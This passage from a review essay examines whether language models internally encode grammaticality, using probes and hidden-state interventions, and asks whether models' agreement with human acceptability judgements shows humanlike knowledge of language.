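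They computed $\theta$ from 1,600 sentences at a time, drawn from a collection of 4,066 including the journal sentences from the 2013 survey and examples from a syntax textbook. They tested the resulting probe on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP, each covering one type of contrast, and did this for 25 open models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

The probe succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets (13.4%) in the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 63 (94.0%) in the largest, Qwen3-14B. In all the other models it succeeded on at least 27.

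These percentages are success rates, not accuracies. A probe succeeded on a set if it was more accurate than a probe with randomly shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points, so a probe that was right 56% of the time could pass. In five of the strongest models, successful English probes classified about 67% of sentences correctly on average. The hidden states of these models therefore contain a widespread signal, but it is far from reliable for judging individual sentences.

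Li and Kim always used the last layer, whereas Wang and colleagues searched for the best one, which was usually in the middle. This probably explains some of the difference in accuracy. At choosing between the two sentences in a pair, Li and Kim's probe was up to 13.4 points worse than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones.

The signal appears only once the sentence contains an error. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong until "likes". Probes found no signal at the token before the error, but they did find one at the error and at the end of the sentence. Many of these probes were built from one type of contrast and still worked on others, so they were not just recognising one kind of mistake.

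### Making improbable sentences the good ones

Since grammatical sentences are usually more probable than their ungrammatical partners, $\theta$ might simply point from improbable sentences to probable ones. Li and Kim tested this by reversing the relationship, computing $\theta$ from grammatical sentences among the 20% least probable and ungrammatical sentences among the 20% most probable. A probe that had learned probability would then favour improbable sentences and should do no better than chance on ordinary test sentences.

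Accuracy hardly changed. It fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and in one model it rose by 6.1. Except in the smallest models, nearly every probe that had succeeded before still did.

This rules out the idea that the probe only measures the probability of the whole sentence, but it could still be measuring the probability of individual words. An agreement error makes one word very unexpected, and the hidden state might encode this even when the sentence as a whole is fairly probable. In Lau and colleagues' experiments, a score based on the most unexpected word worked best for a linguist's examples. Comparing the probes with such a score would be a useful next step.

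### Removing plausibility, truth and vividness

Li and Kim also asked whether the probe detects grammaticality or acceptability in general. They used 26 sets of grammatical sentences that differ in other properties, such as plausibility, truth, or how easy the scene is to picture. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on 11.2% of these sets, and probes for the other properties succeeded on 11.5% of the grammaticality sets. Probes for one grammatical contrast succeeded on 55.9% of the grammaticality sets. Grammaticality overlaps somewhat with the other properties, but much less than grammatical contrasts overlap with each other.

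To find out whether the overlap explained the probe's success, they removed it. If $\phi$ is the direction for another property, then

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

is what remains of $\theta$ once the part that points along $\phi$ is gone. With $\theta$ = (3, 1) and $\phi$ = (0, 2), for example, $\theta'$ is (3, 0). The probe worked almost as well after they had removed the average direction of the 26 other properties, or the single direction most similar to $\theta$. When they instead removed the average direction of 26 other probes for grammaticality, it could no longer tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

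In another test, every sentence was implausible, whether grammatical or not. Accuracy fell by only about one point on average. Li and Kim conclude that the probe picks up both grammaticality and general acceptability, but mainly grammaticality.

The conclusion is reasonable for the properties tested, but acceptability also depends on memory load. A harder test would be whether the probe classifies the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog as grammatical and the one about the patient and the nurse as ungrammatical, since people's reactions to both arguably conflict with the grammar.

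### Encoded information and used information

Probing can extract information from a hidden state that the model never uses, which is a general weakness of the field. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models. Of the probing studies, 85% reported finding syntactic information. Their success rate hardly varied between types of construction, although the models' performance did. If probing measured what a model can do with a construction, the two should vary together. The review also found that 81% of methods only observed models and did not intervene in them.

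Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, used probes on the hidden states of 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend on which others, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Models whose hidden states revealed more of this structure were not significantly better overall at choosing the grammatical sentence in BLiMP. For some difficult contrasts, the researchers also checked whether the probe found the one link that should settle the choice. The probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time.

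This finding doesn't contradict the 2026 results, because the two sets of probes tested for different things. A model could encode whether a sentence is grammatical even if a probe recovers the sentence's structure poorly. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that a model relies on what a probe finds when choosing the right sentence.

### Changing the hidden state

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by altering that information and seeing whether the output changes. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) did this for each of the 67 BLiMP contrasts in seven models. They found the 1% of units (individual numbers in a hidden state) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and set them to zero. Accuracy on other pairs of the same type fell by 7.6 points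 on average, compared with 1.7 points when they set random units to zero. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma.

No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 contrasts. This is compatible with Li and Kim's general direction, because that direction combines all the numbers in a hidden state, so different contrasts can change the combined value through different units.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, made a more precise change. English speakers tend to accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but not "I know what she hates art and loves", although both take a question word out of one of two joined phrases. The researchers searched for a single direction $a$, of length 1, along which they could alter the hidden state:

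$$b' = b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

$b$ is the hidden state for the bad sentence and $s$ is the hidden state for a good one. The formula gives $b$ the same position along $a$ as $s$ and leaves the rest of $b$ unchanged. After this change, the models processed the bad sentence much more like a good one, predicting that it could end after the second verb. This also worked with verb phrases that weren't used in the search.

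Sentences of intermediate acceptability tended to fall between the extremes along this direction, which is hard to explain if the direction only flips the output. However, the three models were small, with about half a billion parameters or fewer. Boguraev and Mahowald also say they can't rule out that the direction represents a simpler property, such as whether the first verb takes an object.

There is similar evidence across languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, found directions that control agreement or question formation in one language and applied them in others. This affected the same construction in the other languages much more than unrelated constructions, especially when the languages had similar syntax.

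These interventions target particular constructions. Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim only measured their general directions, and Li and Kim leave open how a sentence ends up on one side or the other. The obvious experiment is to move a sentence's representation along the general direction and see whether the model's predictions, or its answers about the sentence, change accordingly.

In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a different kind of judgement. People accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. The researchers shifted hidden states in six post-trained models along directions for properties such as how common a feature is, and the models' ratings of such claims moved as predicted. The models were rating whether claims were right rather than whether they were grammatical,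 but the same method could be applied to grammaticality ratings.

A base model outputs only probabilities for the next word, so any grammatical information it uses must affect those probabilities. It can therefore represent grammaticality separately from probability only by encoding the two in different directions in its hidden state.

### Whose labels and which models

Li and Kim trained their probe on linguists' labels, and BLiMP's labels also come from linguists. Where lay participants disagree with those labels, a probe is scored as correct only if it matches the linguists. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their training sentences but not in their tests. A probe trained separately on lay ratings of disputed sentences could show whether the hidden states also encode ordinary speakers' preferences.

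Both groups used base models. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid the effects of instruction training on probabilities, and Li and Kim wanted to avoid models that had learned to talk about grammar. Li and Kim acknowledge that ordinary training text may still contain language lessons and papers about grammaticality, including the one that introduced BLiMP.

Outside researchers cannot train such probes on ChatGPT because they have no access to its hidden states. The results make it plausible that a large chatbot also encodes grammaticality, since the signal was stronger in larger models. They do not show whether the February 2023 version did, or whether it internally distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even when it judged single sentences incorrectly.

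### Implicature

No one seems to have published a comparable probe for scalar implicature yet. The closest studies rely on models' outputs. Kou and colleagues interrupted models' written reasoning to see which interpretation they would choose, and Cho compared probabilities with prompted answers.

Such a probe would be harder to design. Scrambling a sentence reliably makes it ungrammatical, but no comparable change reliably produces an enriched reading, and people differ in which reading they adopt. One option is to keep the sentence the same and change the context. In the beach story, "Julie found a crab or a starfish" could follow a question about what she found or a question about who found something. But the hidden state would also contain information about the question, so a probe could succeed by detecting which question was asked, even if the model interpreted "or" the same way both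 times.

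## Does agreement with people show that a model knows language as they do?

The best models of 2025 chose the sentence that linguists accept in nearly every pair from the 2013 survey. This agreement is some evidence that the models know English grammar much as people do, because a model with the same knowledge would make the same choices. But different knowledge might also lead to those choices, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

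### Whether a language model is a theory of language

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, makes the boldest claim for the models. He argues that they are genuine theories of language, and better ones than Chomsky's tradition of generative linguistics has produced. He compares training a model to fitting an equation. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance $r$ or with its square. She can write

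$$F(r,\alpha) = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

and find the $\alpha$ that best fits her measurements. If it is close to 0, the second theory is right, so fitting the parameter has decided between the theories. A language model has billions of parameters, and on Piantadosi's view its training searches a huge space of theories for the one that best predicts text. He adds that developers did not have to build in any of the grammatical principles that generative linguists thought a learner must start with.

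Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, object that predicting something is not the same as explaining it, since someone can predict that an apple will fall without knowing about gravity. They also write that these programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, even perfect judgements of English could not explain why human languages take the forms they do.

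The claim about impossible languages seems to be wrong as stated. In *Mission* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues compared how well models learned English and altered versions of it that break patterns found in human languages, and every altered version was harder to learn. This doesn't show that models can't learn such languages, and people may be able to learn them too. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language, although they may have treated it as a puzzle.

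In his reply to Piantadosi, Katzir argues that if models resembled people, they should draw the same distinctions after exposure to the same amount of language. He asked ChatGPT to compare two sentences about someone's arrival. The acceptable one described the person as someone "that Mary met yesterday and that John will talk to Ed about tomorrow". The other was ungrammatical because it added "his new idea" after "about", but ChatGPT preferred it. English-speaking children master this pattern from far less data. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put the difference at several orders of magnitude.

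Piantadosi accepts that models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears. He thinks they need most of it to learn meaning and facts about the world, and cites research in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words learned most features of syntax. Katzir's example is also out of date, since GPT-4 gave the expected ratings to 83% of Johnsen's similar English sentences. Katzir would answer that success after more training is irrelevant, and he is right if the question is how children learn. But the amount of data matters less for deciding what adults know, because two learners can reach the same knowledge from different amounts of experience.

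A third group thinks that models can inform linguistics without being theories of the human mind. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) treat language models as model systems, which can suggest hypotheses about people by showing how something unlike a brain learns grammatical structure. Philip Resnik objected that if aliens learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, we would have no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that scientists who study dolphins would still learn a lot from a shark. This is a good defence of studying models, but it gives up the inference from behaviour to mechanism, because studying a shark would not show that dolphins use echoes.

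### The same verdict by different routes

Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont accused Piantadosi of a logical fallacy. A model that works as people do would behave as they do, but the behaviour doesn't prove that it works that way, just as being wet doesn't prove that someone has been swimming. Piantadosi agrees that the argument is not deductive, but replies that hardly any scientific argument is, since evidence can favour a theory without proving it.

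How much it does so depends on the test. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

where "same" means that the model has the same knowledge as people and "match" means that its judgements match theirs. Suppose a model with the same knowledge would match people 95% of the time. If a model with different knowledge would match them only 5% of the time, a match multiplies the odds of shared knowledge by 19. If it would match them 80% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2. Easy contrasts such as "I hate eating sushi" and "I seem eating sushi" are probably of the second kind.

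English questions show how two rules can give the same result on simple sentences. To turn "The dog is barking" into "Is the dog barking?", a learner could move the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking can swim". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?", while moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Can the dog that is barking swim?". Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which recurrent networks trained to form questions learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 other researchers used the same data with a different training objective, and their models learned the rule based on structure. Knowing only that a model learned from strings of words therefore doesn't show which rule it learned, so a researcher has to test it on sentences where the rules give different results.

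People and models almost certainly differ in memory. Lappin cites Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen's argument that models outperform people on many linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to all the earlier text. People lose track of distant words and have to filter what they remember. When people reject a sentence because it overloads their memory, a model that also rejects it probably does so for another reason. Lappin concludes that models can match or exceed human performance on linguistic tasks while processing language quite differently.

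### What makes people and models accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria"

Researchers can also check whether people and models base their judgements on the same considerations. Abassy and colleagues did this in October 2026 for generics, which are statements about kinds, such as "Ducks lay eggs". People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes carry it.

An earlier study by Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues explained such judgements with two factors. Prevalence, $P$, is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. Cue validity, $C$, is how likely something with the property is to belong to the kind, from −3 to +3. For statements that attribute a property to a kind, people's average acceptability ratings, also from −3 to +3, followed

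$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P \times C)$$

Because of the last term, prevalence affects the predicted rating less when the property is distinctive. At a prevalence of 10, the predicted rating is −1.4 with a cue validity of 0 and +0.7 with a cue validity of 2. Raising prevalence to 90 adds 3.2 points in the first case but only 1.6 in the second.

Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models for the same three ratings. Both factors affected the models' judgements in the same direction as people's. Prevalence usually mattered less for distinctive properties, though the difference was rarely significant in any single model. The two factors explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings and between 3% and 42% of the variation in each model's. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because each human rating was an average over participants, while each model gave only one rating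 per question.

Other factors accounted for some of the rest. Like people, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", which is true of most Canadians but not characteristic of them. Some psychologists think people accept a statement more readily when it describes a striking or dangerous property, but this made almost no difference to the models. The most important factor was whether the model judged the statement factually accurate. Nobody has collected people's accuracy ratings for these statements, so people may rely on accuracy just as much, despite the apparent difference.

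The researchers also pushed the hidden states of six of the models along a direction for each factor. The table shows how much this changed the acceptability rating, as a range across the six.

| Direction | Change in rating per unit of push |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | +0.59 to +2.50 |
| Prevalence | +0.47 to +1.82 |
| Cue validity | +0.30 to +1.81 |
| Characteristic of the kind | +0.18 to +1.52 |
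| Striking | +0.22 to +0.51 |
| Claims too much | −0.88 to −0.11 |
| Random direction | −0.09 to +0.11 |

The negative effect of "claims too much" suggests that the directions encoded more than a tendency to give high numbers. The models rated this factor on the same scale as acceptability, so such a tendency alone would have raised its rating.

Because a push can be larger than any natural difference, the researchers ran a second test in which they swapped the positions of low-rated and high-rated items along each direction. Swaps for accuracy changed the rating by up to 1.8 points in five of the six models, while swaps for strikingness changed it by at most 0.07. The models evidently encode how striking a property is but hardly use it in their ratings.

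This is better evidence of shared considerations than agreement alone, but it covers only part of how the models decide. Generics also make claims about the world, so judging them takes more than knowledge of English. For grammaticality, the nearest equivalent comes from Cuneo and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's ratings of questions fell for the same reason as people's, but did not intervene in the model.

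### Twelve experiments on ChatGPT

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, looked for human patterns across a wider range of language. They repeated 12 psycholinguistic experiments with versions of ChatGPT from December 2022 to February 2023, presenting every item 1,000 times. ChatGPT showed the human pattern in 10 of the 12 experiments, and Vicuna, added in a revised version of the paper, showed it in seven. The table gives six of the comparisons for ChatGPT.

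| Response | Condition expected to raise it | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a made-up word round | 79% ("maluma") | 49% ("takete") |
| Uses "she" for an invented name | 71% ("Pelcra") | 25% ("Pelcrad") |
| Infers that Sharon, who stepped on glass, cut her foot | 51% (she called for help) | 26% (she was looking for her watch) |
| Uses an American word such as "apartment" | 93% (American listener) | 91% (British listener) |
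| Chooses a short word such as "math" | 26% (predictable from context) | 20% (unpredictable) |
| Takes "with a rifle" to describe the poacher | 6% (two poachers) | 6% (one poacher) |

The first four count among the ten successes. One success is a difference of only two percentage points, while a difference of six counts as a failure because it varied too much between items to be significant. With 1,000 runs, even a tiny effect can be significant if it is consistent. The score of 10 out of 12 therefore counts significant effects in the same direction as people's, whatever their size. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that many effects seemed to differ substantially in size from the human ones, although changes to the materials often ruled out a direct comparison.

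Some of ChatGPT's successes may also have a simple cause. After reading about a man who accepted a "post" in a firm, both people and ChatGPT were more likely to associate "post" with work than with mail. Cai and colleagues point out that a transformer's representation of each word depends on the preceding text, which would produce this effect. This explanation leaves open whether human memory produces the effect in a similar way.

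### Silent repairs

One of the 12 experiments is relevant to how ChatGPT rated ungrammatical sentences. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often assume that a "to" is missing and that the daughter received the candle. They make such repairs less often for "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", probably because people leave words out more often than they add them. ChatGPT followed the same pattern, repairing 92% of sentences of the first kind and 56% of the second.

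Qiu and colleagues use this idea, called error normalisation, to explain why ChatGPT's magnitude estimates separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences less sharply than people's did. If ChatGPT implicitly corrected a faulty sentence before rating it, the rating would be too high. The paraphrases by later models in *Explain-then-Process* give some support, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted an ungrammatical sentence after giving a paraphrase that removed the fault.

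This explanation has three problems. First, ChatGPT rated the same sentences on the Likert scale, where its preference for the grammatical ones was nearly as large as people's. Repairs should have weakened that preference too, so the milder estimates may have more to do with the task. Second, people also repair sentences, so normalisation can explain a difference from them only if ChatGPT does it more. Third, a model can understand what a sentence was meant to say and still give it a low rating. A researcher could test the proposal by having a model rate and paraphrase each sentence, then checking whether the ungrammatical sentences it repairs are the ones it rates too highly.

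### Examples the models may have read

Linguists' example sentences are on the internet, along with the asterisks that mark the ungrammatical ones, so a model might agree with linguists because their judgements were in its training data. There seems to be no published test of this for the 148 phenomena, though researchers have run related checks on other material.

Cai and colleagues repeated their analyses without the items printed in the original articles, and ChatGPT's results held with one exception. When asked "Snoopy is a black and white cat in what famous Charles Schulz comic strip?", many people fail to notice that Snoopy is a dog. They are more likely to notice the mistake if the question has "mouse" instead of "cat". ChatGPT reported 13% of errors like "cat" and 17% of errors like "mouse", but the difference was no longer significant without the printed items. Memory of those items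 may have contributed to the original difference, or too few items may have been left to detect a small effect.

*LingGym* (2025) describes a more direct test, using multiple-choice questions based on examples from published grammars of various languages. Given only the original sentences, with no explanation of the language, all the models scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and larger models did better. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training. That is plausible, but clues in the answer options could have produced the same results. The questions also did not ask which sentences were acceptable.

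Another approach is to exclude sentences that models may have seen in training. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian collection of 45,000 minimal pairs, leaves out any pair whose grammatical sentence was detected in the training text of at least one of 25 models. Jang and colleagues used sentences that, as Lappin notes, appeared online after their models' training dates, and GPT-4o's ratings still matched people's closely. Memory of particular sentences therefore can't explain all agreement about acceptability. However, most of Jang and colleagues' sentences contained errors from machine translation, which are easier to spot than many of the contrasts in syntax articles.

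Testing a model on new sentences does not fully solve the problem, because a model trained on a syntax textbook could apply the textbook's rules to them, as a linguistics student can. This possibility is irrelevant to someone who wants help with an essay, but it matters for theories of how speakers come to know their language, because children learn to speak without reading about syntax.

### When the task is at fault

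A model can also disagree with people for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of language. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can make explicit judgements about it. Many linguists have thought that a formal set of rules could represent a speaker's grammar. Futrell and Mahowald note that even if such a set were exactly right, nobody could ask it in English whether a sentence was grammatical.

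Some test questions are hard for experts too. Elliot Murphy and colleagues told models to pretend that "glart" means both a group of alien creatures and the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues intended and added that the answer depended on who the subject of the verb was. A wrong answer to this question would be weak evidence of how well a model knows ordinary English.

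The rifle experiment's materials were flawed. In "The hunter killed the dangerous poacher with a rifle", a reader who knows there were two poachers has a reason to think the rifle identifies the one who died, but "dangerous" already identifies him. Cai and colleagues removed the adjective when they tested Vicuna, and its responses showed an effect of context once they also excluded the published items. ChatGPT's failure may therefore have come from the wording.

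It is fair to blame the task for a model's failure only if one also predicts that the model will do better when the task changes. Without testing that prediction, a defender of language models could explain away any failure. The early OpenAI models that accepted nearly every sentence did do better when researchers compared the probabilities of the sentences within each pair. Agreement calls for the same caution, because two very different systems can look alike on a task with only easy contrasts.

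### Averages and individuals

Most comparisons use average human ratings, which may not describe any individual. Suppose that half of a group accept a generic when the property is common, and the other half accept it when the property is distinctive. Their average rating will depend on both factors, so a model that weighed both would match it perfectly without resembling anyone in the group. Ryu and colleagues fitted their equation to averages, so it can't show whether individuals combine the factors.

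The same problem arises with grammaticality. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* reports separate results for each participant, which show that people differ systematically in what they accept. Repeated runs of one model can't reproduce such differences.

Researchers could instead describe a different speaker in each prompt. ChatGPT gave the American meaning of words like "bonnet" 46% of the time when the person it was talking to claimed to be American and 36% when the person claimed to be British. This shows that it adapts to a listener, but not that it can answer as that listener would. A convincing simulation would also have to reproduce which judgements go together, so that simulated speakers who accept one disputed construction also accept the others that real speakers of that kind accept.

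### Models in place of informants

Whether a model could replace a linguist's informants or an experimenter's participants depends more on whether its answers predict theirs than on whether it knows language as they do. The case for using one is mainly practical, since it can judge thousands of sentences in a day and fatigue doesn't affect its judgements. On clear contrasts in English it nearly always agrees with people, and in Tang and Qu's forced-choice experiment it predicted the majority choice about as well as a panel of five people. It is also convenient for testing materials, for example to check whether an item has an unintended second meaning.

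That comparison also weakens the case, because it is easy to find five speakers of a language like English. Informants are scarcest for languages with few speakers and little written text, which models are likely to handle worst. How closely models match people also varies with the type of sentence. Liu and Reiter found a closer match on word forms and grammatical agreement than on phenomena that depend heavily on meaning. Where lay participants reject the experts' labels, models' judgements still tend to match those labels, so models are least reliable as substitutes for participants where an experiment would be most informative.

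When a speaker rejects a sentence, that is a fact about the language that linguists want to explain, whereas a model's rejection is a prediction about speakers and may be wrong. Abassy and colleagues warn against using models in place of participants without checking the models' judgements. Checking every judgement would defeat the purpose of using a model, but a researcher could check a sample. For example, a linguist could have a model judge 500 new sentences several times each and then ask people about 50 of them. Some of the 50 should come at random from the sentences that got the same answer every time, because a consistent answer can still be wrong.
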